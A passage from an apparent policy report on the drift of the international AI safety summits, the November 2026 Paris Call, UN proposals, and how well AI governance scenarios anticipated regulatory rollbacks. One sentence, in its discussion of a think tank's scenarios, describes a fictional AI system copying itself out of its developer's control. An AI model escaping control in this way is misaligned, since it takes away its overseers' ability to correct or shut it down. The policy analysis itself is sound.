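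Governments wrote about AI's benefits from the first summit. The first sentence of the Bletchley Declaration is about "enormous global opportunities", and later passages cover health, education and the digital divide. By the New Delhi summit in 2026, governments had stopped writing about AI's dangers alongside its benefits.

### How far the agenda drifted

The summits' names are the simplest evidence of drift. Bletchley was called a "Safety" summit, Paris an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit, while Seoul's name gave no theme. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a move from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to the "real-world impact of AI" in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The leaders in Seoul and Paris referred to Bletchley,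 but the New Delhi Declaration names no earlier summit.

The summits' agenda began to widen before Trump was re-elected, so his return to office doesn't explain the change. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 refers to the "upcoming AI Action Summit" in France, so the word "Safety" had gone from the name almost six months before the US election. The three equal goals also date from Seoul, when Biden was president. Someone writing scenarios in the summer of 2024 could have seen the agenda widening without predicting anything about American politics.

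Some of the safety work continued outside the declarations. In Seoul, ministers welcomed an interim scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The full version, the International AI Safety Report, appeared in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Governments at that summit still had a joint assessment of the risks when they agreed a text that left out those risks.

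The national testing institutes also continued to work together, as ten countries and the EU had planned in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has dropped "safety" from its name, as have the American and British institutes. It still compares tests of advanced models, which is much of what its founders intended.

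The company pledges from Seoul are also still in place, and more companies were added in February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This does not rule out a rollback, because the pledges allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. A company could loosen its own safety framework and stay on the list. A coder would have to compare successive versions of each framework to detect this, and any weakening would be a rollback by that company, whatever happened at the summits.

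There is also a case that widening the agenda was an improvement. Only three African countries were among the signatories at Bletchley, compared with seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. A government with few data centres and no leading AI company has little say over how developers test frontier models, but it has an obvious interest in access to computing power. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, so the newcomers mostly joined the original group instead of replacing it. (Nigeria and Türkiye are the exceptions.)

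This argument explains why governments added subjects but not why they removed one. The New Delhi text could have covered both access and catastrophic risk, as the Bletchley Declaration did in its way. Perhaps some countries would have refused to sign a text that did, or perhaps the hosts did not think it worth the trouble. Either way, the agenda drifted, even if widening it was worthwhile.

### A lapsed promise on thresholds

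The argument for calling this a rollback starts with the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, including through "future international AI Safety Summits". If later summits hardly discuss those risks, the signatories have arguably weakened that commitment without withdrawing it.

But they also resolved to bring in more countries, and they left themselves free to work through other bodies. The testing network and the scientific report are both ways to sustain cooperation on frontier risks. It would be different if governments had closed the network or cancelled the report without replacing it.

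The promise in Seoul to work on risk thresholds is a better candidate for a reversal. It had a subject and a date, and the UK government announced it under the title *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Nine months later, the Paris statement contained neither thresholds nor a plan to agree on them. Officials may have discussed proposals in private, but a planner counting on internationally agreed limits by February 2025 did not get them.

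Whether this counts as a rollback depends on how much weight one gives the word "ambition". The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for consideration, but they did not promise to adopt limits. Nobody announced that the work had ended. The episode resembles the broken treaties in Intelligence Rising, except that here nobody seems to have hidden anything.

The summit series is therefore best coded as standing still and logged as drift, with the thresholds marked as disputed. Between Bletchley and New Delhi there was one rollback on a generous count and none on a strict one. The distinction may not have mattered much to someone whose plan depended on the summits, because a yearly meeting that stops discussing risk limits will not produce any, even if every earlier declaration is still in force.

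### The Paris Call of November 2026

Safety returned to the international agenda in the autumn of 2026, but outside the summit series. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had not signed the call at that point. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

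The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. By the next day, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but it no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which left nine companies.

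The signatories agreed to do several things that the New Delhi text had left out:

- build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control
- publish test results in a standard format, apart from sensitive findings
- share information about serious incidents and explore whether a joint mechanism would help
- give employees and others a safe way to report concerns about systemic risks

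Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This promise is more specific than anything about shutdown in the Seoul pledges. They promised less on outside testing, agreeing to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA criticized it as too weak. The Call is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments in one respect, because it has no equivalent of their promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold. But it refers to those commitments as part of its groundwork, so the signatories appear to be adding to them rather than replacing them.

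Its reach is also much smaller. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the original pledges in Seoul signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did China or the US, although Stanciuc notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Only five of the 28 countries at Bletchley are on the longer list of governments.

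The Paris Call counts as a small tightening for the governments and companies that signed it. It isn't a re-tightening on the strict count, because no earlier summit commitment had been repealed or withdrawn. The signatories stay at 1 on the scale, because their promise to build a framework is voluntary.

### The UN call and the Geneva summit

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a broader measure, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged UN members to develop it within a year, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a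 testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

He repeated the idea at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to build cooperation through two new UN bodies: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and an international scientific panel. Signatories of the 2025 Paris statement had reaffirmed their commitment to start both. The Paris summit dropped most of the language about risk, but it also helped create a forum where governments could return to the subject.

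The Barbados summit addressed both safety and inclusion, which suggests that governments did not have to choose between them. The host was a small country with no leading AI company, and the summit's name included "Safety" again. Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and shared regional pools of chips so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Their final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

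The UN framework is still only a proposal. Guterres became more vocal about AI as the end of his term on 31 December 2026 approached, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). His successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework, and the countries with the most advanced AI companies will have to decide whether to accept independent oversight.

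No summit has been held since New Delhi, so neither the Paris Call nor the UN proposal has yet reversed the series' drift away from safety. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If the governments in Geneva return to the thresholds that their ministers discussed in Seoul, the summits will have returned to their original subject. If they leave the thresholds to smaller groups such as the signatories of the Paris Call, safety will be back on the international agenda, but many of the countries that agreed to discuss it at Bletchley will not be taking part.

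## Scoring the storylines against events

Scoring these storylines may seem unfair, because GO-Science describes scenarios as "never predictions" and its stories are set in 2030, which is still three years away. Since the team wrote them, US policy has reversed once and then moved partway back, and by 2030 it could resemble any of the five storylines.

That is a good reason not to mark a story wrong because it hasn't come true. But officials have used the 2023 set widely across government, according to GO-Science, and any plan they tested on it then had to get through 2025. It is fairer to ask three separate questions of each set:

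- **Level:** did the set include about as much AI governance as there really was at a given time?
- **Direction:** did any story include the kind of change that happened, in particular a government withdrawing an AI rule it already had?
- **Planning:** would a plan that someone had tested on the set have survived 2025?

For a set of scenarios about 2030, any answer about the level of regulation is provisional. The other two answers can be given now, because Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025 and later events can't change that.

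A set of scenarios can do well on one question and badly on another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. A flu pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so planners expected roughly the right kind of disaster. But they had not prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and their plans did not work against COVID-19.

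Showing that an event could happen in a scenario is a weak test of the scenario, because officials don't prepare for everything that a story fails to rule out. The revocation arguably fits all five UK scenarios in this sense, since none of them rules it out. Mengesha and colleagues ran this kind of check on GO-Science's 2026 set and found that each crisis in their own collection could happen in at least two of the five worlds. The check is much more useful for showing that a crisis is not far-fetched by the government's own standards.

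### The closest path that never falls

Some arithmetic shows how far US policy departed from the monotonic assumption. On the 0 to 4 scale, a coder might score federal policy like this:

| Date | Main measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Voluntary company promises | 1 |
| Late 2023 | Biden's reporting duty | 3 |
| 2025 | Revocation of the duty | 1 |
| June 2026 | Voluntary review of new models | 2 |

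Now look for the path that never falls and stays as close as possible to 1, 3, 1, 2. "Close" here means that the squared differences between the two paths add up to the smallest possible total. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and for a short list it can be done by hand:

1. The scores rise from 1 to 3, which the assumption allows, so leave them alone.
2. They then fall from 3 to 1, which it doesn't allow. Replace both scores with their average, 2.
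3. The path is now 1, 2, 2, 2. It never falls, so stop.

The averaging step works because a path that can't fall between two dates does best by staying flat, and the average is the flat value with the smallest total squared error. The error for the whole path is

(1 – 1)² + (3 – 2)² + (1 – 2)² + (2 – 2)² = 2.

The score for 2025 is debatable. After the revocation, the government's testing institute kept testing models by agreement under a new name, which counts as a 2 on the scale. The scores are then 1, 3, 2, 2. Averaging the 3 and the first 2 gives 2.5, but the path would still fall to the final 2, so the last three scores have to be averaged together. That gives about 2.33 and reduces the error to about 0.67. This coding is arguably better, but oddly, it means the new review of June 2026 makes no difference to the score.

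The executive order and the company accord of September 2026 created no legal duties for companies, so the score stays at 2. With that date added, the scores in the first coding are 1, 3, 1, 2 and 2, and the error is still 2. In the second coding, the last four scores average 2.25 and the error rises slightly, to 0.75. The rules were as strict as in June, but the error rose because the flat path is a little too high on the added date.

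These figures are only an illustration. The steps of the scale have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the average of a reporting duty and a company promise has no clear meaning. If the path may use only whole steps, the error for the second coding is 1 instead of 0.67. The choice of dates affects the error even more. Scoring the same history every six months from mid-2023 to mid-2026 gives 1, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, and the error rises to about 4.83.

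The error is above zero regardless of these choices, because it can be zero only if the scores never fall, and they fall after 2023 on either coding. The other results depend on the choices.

The same arithmetic shows why level and direction need separate marks. Here are four invented storylines, scored against the US policy levels of 1, 3, 1, 2. A storyline gets the direction right between two dates if it and US policy both rise, both fall or both stay flat.

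| Invented storyline | Scores | Squared error | Directions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tightening, then no change | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| No change | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Exaggerated reversal | 0, 4, 0, 1 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Steady tightening | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 2 of 3 |

The storyline in which nothing changes is closer to the actual levels of regulation than the one that correctly predicts every change of direction. Scoring only on levels would therefore favor the storyline with no changes, even for a planner whose main worry was sudden change.

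### How the older works do

GO-Science's 2023 set has matched the level of regulation well so far. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a new system has to pass agreed checks, which rates a 1 or a 2 on the scale, and the US federal government is now at 2. None of the five stories has more than moderate global cooperation, and the real summits have produced only voluntary texts. But this test is easy for a set to pass, because the more widely its stories differ, the more likely one of them is to be about right.

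Under the strict count, the set fails on direction because no scenario clearly describes a rollback of regulation. The only candidate is the remark about regulations changing in other countries, which could mean almost anything. A reader of this set could therefore have a fair idea of how much AI regulation there would be in 2026 without knowing that the US would drop its main rule before then.

| Work | Level | Direction | Planning |
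|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 set | About right so far | Missed, or one vague hint | Depends on the precaution the planner chose |
| The Millennium Project | Too early to judge, since the stories are about 2050 | Disputed | A hint, in leaders who ignore their predecessors' strategies |
| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* | Right that rules are patchy, too low on testing and reporting | Missed | No |
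| dw2 | Roughly right to 2026, with commitments but no binding AI rules | Missed | No |
| Intelligence Rising | Varied from game to game | Caught, for international agreements | Probably, for a plan that relied on such an agreement |

Kokotajlo's storyline gets the toughest test because it ends in 2026, so it can already be checked against events. Chip exports are the fairest subject for that check. He correctly predicted that the US would restrict them, but in his story the controls stay in place, whereas the US loosened its controls in 2025. A company planning around permanent controls would have found no warning of that change in the story.

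The entry by dw2 scored low, so a planner shouldn't use the story to test whether a plan would still work after a repeal. The low marks don't mean that he misjudged what governments were likely to do, because the story describes what should happen.

Intelligence Rising is the only one of these that gave its users a good reason to ask what a new US president might do to earlier agreements. A British official might not have learned this from playing, because the facilitators noticed the pattern over many games, and in any single game the dice might have kept the same party in office.

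### A plan that relied on American reports

The planning question is easiest to answer for a particular plan. For example, the British official from the earlier stress test expects, in early 2024, to learn about new models from the safety reports that companies must give the US government. This plan could fail if the government didn't pass the reports on, or if it stopped collecting them.

None of GO-Science's five scenarios directly covers the possibility that the US government stops collecting the reports. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" comes closest, because poor relations could keep the reports from reaching Britain. The end of the reporting duty had the same effect in 2025.

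The scenarios could also have helped the official notice that the reporting duty's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a weakness. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the breakthrough comes from open source developers whose systems need less computing power. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrower systems that also need somewhat less. In either scenario, important models could stay below the threshold and go unreported while the rule remained in force.

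Whether the stress test would have saved the plan depends on what the official did next:

| Precaution | Washington keeps the reports to itself | The reports miss smaller models | Washington ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with Washington to share the reports | Helps | No help | No help |
| Ask Washington to lower the threshold | No help | Helps | No help |
| Get test results directly from companies | Helps if they cooperate | Helps if they cooperate | Helps if they cooperate |
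| Pass a British reporting law | Helps for companies that Britain can reach | Helps if the law covers such models | Helps for companies that Britain can reach |

An agreement with Washington is the obvious solution to the problem in AI Disrupts the Workforce, and it is much quicker than passing a law. An official who chose it could have reported that the plan now worked in every scenario. But the agreement would have been useless in January 2025, because companies no longer had to write the reports it guaranteed access to.

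Getting results directly from companies would have been more reliable, although most of the developers that promised access at Bletchley were slow to give it. A British law would have been the safest choice, but it might not have been ready in time. The scenarios describe 2030, so an official could reasonably have scheduled a fallback for 2027 or 2028. But the American duty ended about a year after the plan was made. California's law, which replaced some of the lost information, took effect almost a year after that.

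Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose between precautions like these without predicting which scenario will happen. They list abilities a government might need and rate each one against every scenario in a large collection. An ability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it applies there, is at least moderately effective and doesn't do too much harm to others. They then count the scenarios in which it passes, weighting them all equally. In the table above, direct access to test results and a British reporting law can both help in all three columns, while the two deals with Washington help in one each. Direct access and the law would tie, so the official would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as how soon each could be ready.

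The method's results still depend on which scenarios it uses. The pilot study covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every selection rule, but it might have ranked lower if one of the scenarios had involved a partner government abandoning its own rules. The pilot ranking is also tentative, because the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

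### Whether the scenarios of 2025 were different

Authors who published in 2025 could have known about the revocation before they finished writing. Their scenario sets are therefore another test of whether earlier authors left out reversal because they had no example of it.

*The future of AI*, published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, is the best evidence that some scenarios allow for regulation to be reversed. It has five scenarios with two endings each, all told in dated stages from mid-2025. Most of the new policies are restrictions, such as the bans on open release of the largest models in several endings. But two of the ten endings contain a clear rollback. Both follow from a scenario called Diplomacy, in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and frightens governments into acting.

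One of these endings, Licensed utopia, has more changes of direction than anything in the older sets:

| Date in the story | What governments do | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | The US and China stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public | Tightening |
| Later in 2029 | Both partly relax the ban after researchers make models harder to misuse | Rollback |
| 2031 | Dozens of countries sign a treaty that makes companies get licences for advanced models | Re-tightening |
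| September 2032 | Treaty members raise the level of capability that they allow | Loosening, as the treaty permits |
| Soon afterwards | They suspend new licences after an attempt to steal a model | Re-tightening |

The 2029 rollback is a success story, since governments relax the ban once there is less reason for it. A planner would probably expect it. The other ending, Unstable pause, is closer to what happened in 2025. A new US president inherits the ban, and the head of the leading AI company argues that it is slowing the country's growth and eroding its lead over China. In 2031 the president lets the company run its most advanced system for a year on approved scientific projects in secure government facilities. China does the same within days.

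In this story, a new president weakens a predecessor's AI policy in order to compete, which happens in none of the older written stories. The story ends there, so a planner can't see what happens to the governments and researchers who had relied on the policy.

Two more endings include a rollback if disputed cases are counted. Both follow from the scenario Take-off, in which the EU revises the code of practice for its AI Act as part of an effort to simplify regulation. The new code is easier on open-source models than on closed American ones, but it is unclear whether it is also easier on open-source models than the old code was. Later, the US president offers to remove legal barriers to AI adoption if a company releases its best model. Counting these two endings raises the number with a rollback from two to four out of ten.

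The set also includes failed attempts at rollback, which are useful to planners too. In both endings of the scenario Big AI, American companies lobby to weaken EU rules and the EU refuses. In one ending, the companies then start suspending their services, so a European business could lose tools it depends on because the EU kept its rules.

*The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations' own commentary, expresses more confidence that rules will last and predicts that the AI Act "will be difficult to amend". That may be right about the Act itself, but Take-off avoids this difficulty because the EU can change a code of practice without passing a new law.

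The reversals in the stories could date from before or after Trump's return, so they don't show that the team had learned from the revocation. Centre for Future Generations began the project in August 2024, sent a first draft to experts in September and updated the stories until April 2025. The team listed the 2024 US election among 25 factors that might shape AI, but not among the nine it used to build the scenarios. It gave export controls, the release of open models and rivalry with China as examples of what the result might affect, but did not mention whether existing AI rules would survive.

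The nine chosen factors could not have produced a reversal by themselves. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries including the US and China adopt a binding safety agreement, and "yes" covers both an agreement that lasts and one that members later relax. The reversals must have come in when the team wrote the stories year by year and had to decide what governments would do next. This suggests that the dated format helped. The format can't be enough on its own, because the dated storylines by Kokotajlo and dw2 have no clear rollback, though those storylines also had far fewer AI rules to undo.

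*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) describes four scenarios: a coordinated international halt to AI development, a US government project to dominate AI, a "Light-Touch" world of mostly private development, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to stop AI development.

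They considered Light-Touch similar to the world of 2025 but did not think it could last, because governments would get more involved as AI became important to their armies and economies. The US government got more involved thirteen months later, when it set up its review of new models. The forecast was right about the direction of policy after the revocation, though a reader in spring 2025 might have expected the opposite because US policy was getting looser.

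Barnett and Scher discuss at length how one scenario could lead to another. The moves in their summary mostly lead towards more control, or from a dangerous form of control to international coordination. The halt they favour ends only once researchers are justifiably confident that they can continue safely, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. A government might leave much sooner. At the 5 per cent yearly risk of repeal used as an example earlier, a halt would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The real risk for a treaty could be much lower or higher, but if a policy has to last for decades, at least one scenario should show a member withdrawing.

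AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, came out in April 2025. It is another story with dated events, and it has two endings, one in which the US races ahead and one in which it slows down. It was not coded for this report, so it doesn't count for or against the idea that authors had learned. The 2025 works are also less independent than they look, because Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland both advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios.

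GO-Science had more time than any of the others, but its 2026 update still has no clear rollback. The record after the revocation is therefore mixed. Of the sets coded here, only the think tank's would require a planner to work through a clear reversal of an AI rule.

### Hindsight and the opposite mistake

Older scenarios that left out the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI were not bad forecasts, because most executive orders survive the next presidential term. The only fair criticism is that an explorative set of scenarios had no clear example of a repeal.

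One way to check for hindsight is to suppose that Kamala Harris had won in 2024 and kept the order. The sets in which rules only tighten would now look right about the direction of regulation, and the British official's plan would probably still be working. But the stories would be the same, with the same gap, so any criticism that depends on the election result is about luck.

Vague sentences need a similar check, because a sentence that fits either outcome shouldn't count as a correct prediction of the one that happened. The line in AI Disrupts the Workforce about foreign regulations changing looks prophetic to a reader who knows about 2025. If governments had all tightened their rules that year, the same reader might have credited it with predicting that.

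There is also a temptation to replace "rules tighten" with "rules loosen". The path that never rises and is closest to 1, 3, 1, 2 is 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, with an error of 2.5, so over the whole period it fits slightly worse than the path that never falls. The comparison changes completely with the starting date:

| First date counted | Error if rules never loosen | Error if rules never tighten |
|---|---|---|
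| Mid-2023 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Late 2023 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0.5 |

An account that starts with Biden's order would suggest that AI rules get looser, while one that starts with Trump's first year back would suggest that they never do. California and New York contradict the first conclusion whatever the starting date, because they tightened their rules while Washington was loosening its own.

Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, were about terrorism, which skewed its list of the capabilities the country needed. A set of AI scenarios written in 2025 in which every government deregulated would have been one-sided too. An AI company that relied on it would have planned for fewer rules and been unprepared in June 2026, when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable less than two weeks after promising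 that its new review would be voluntary.
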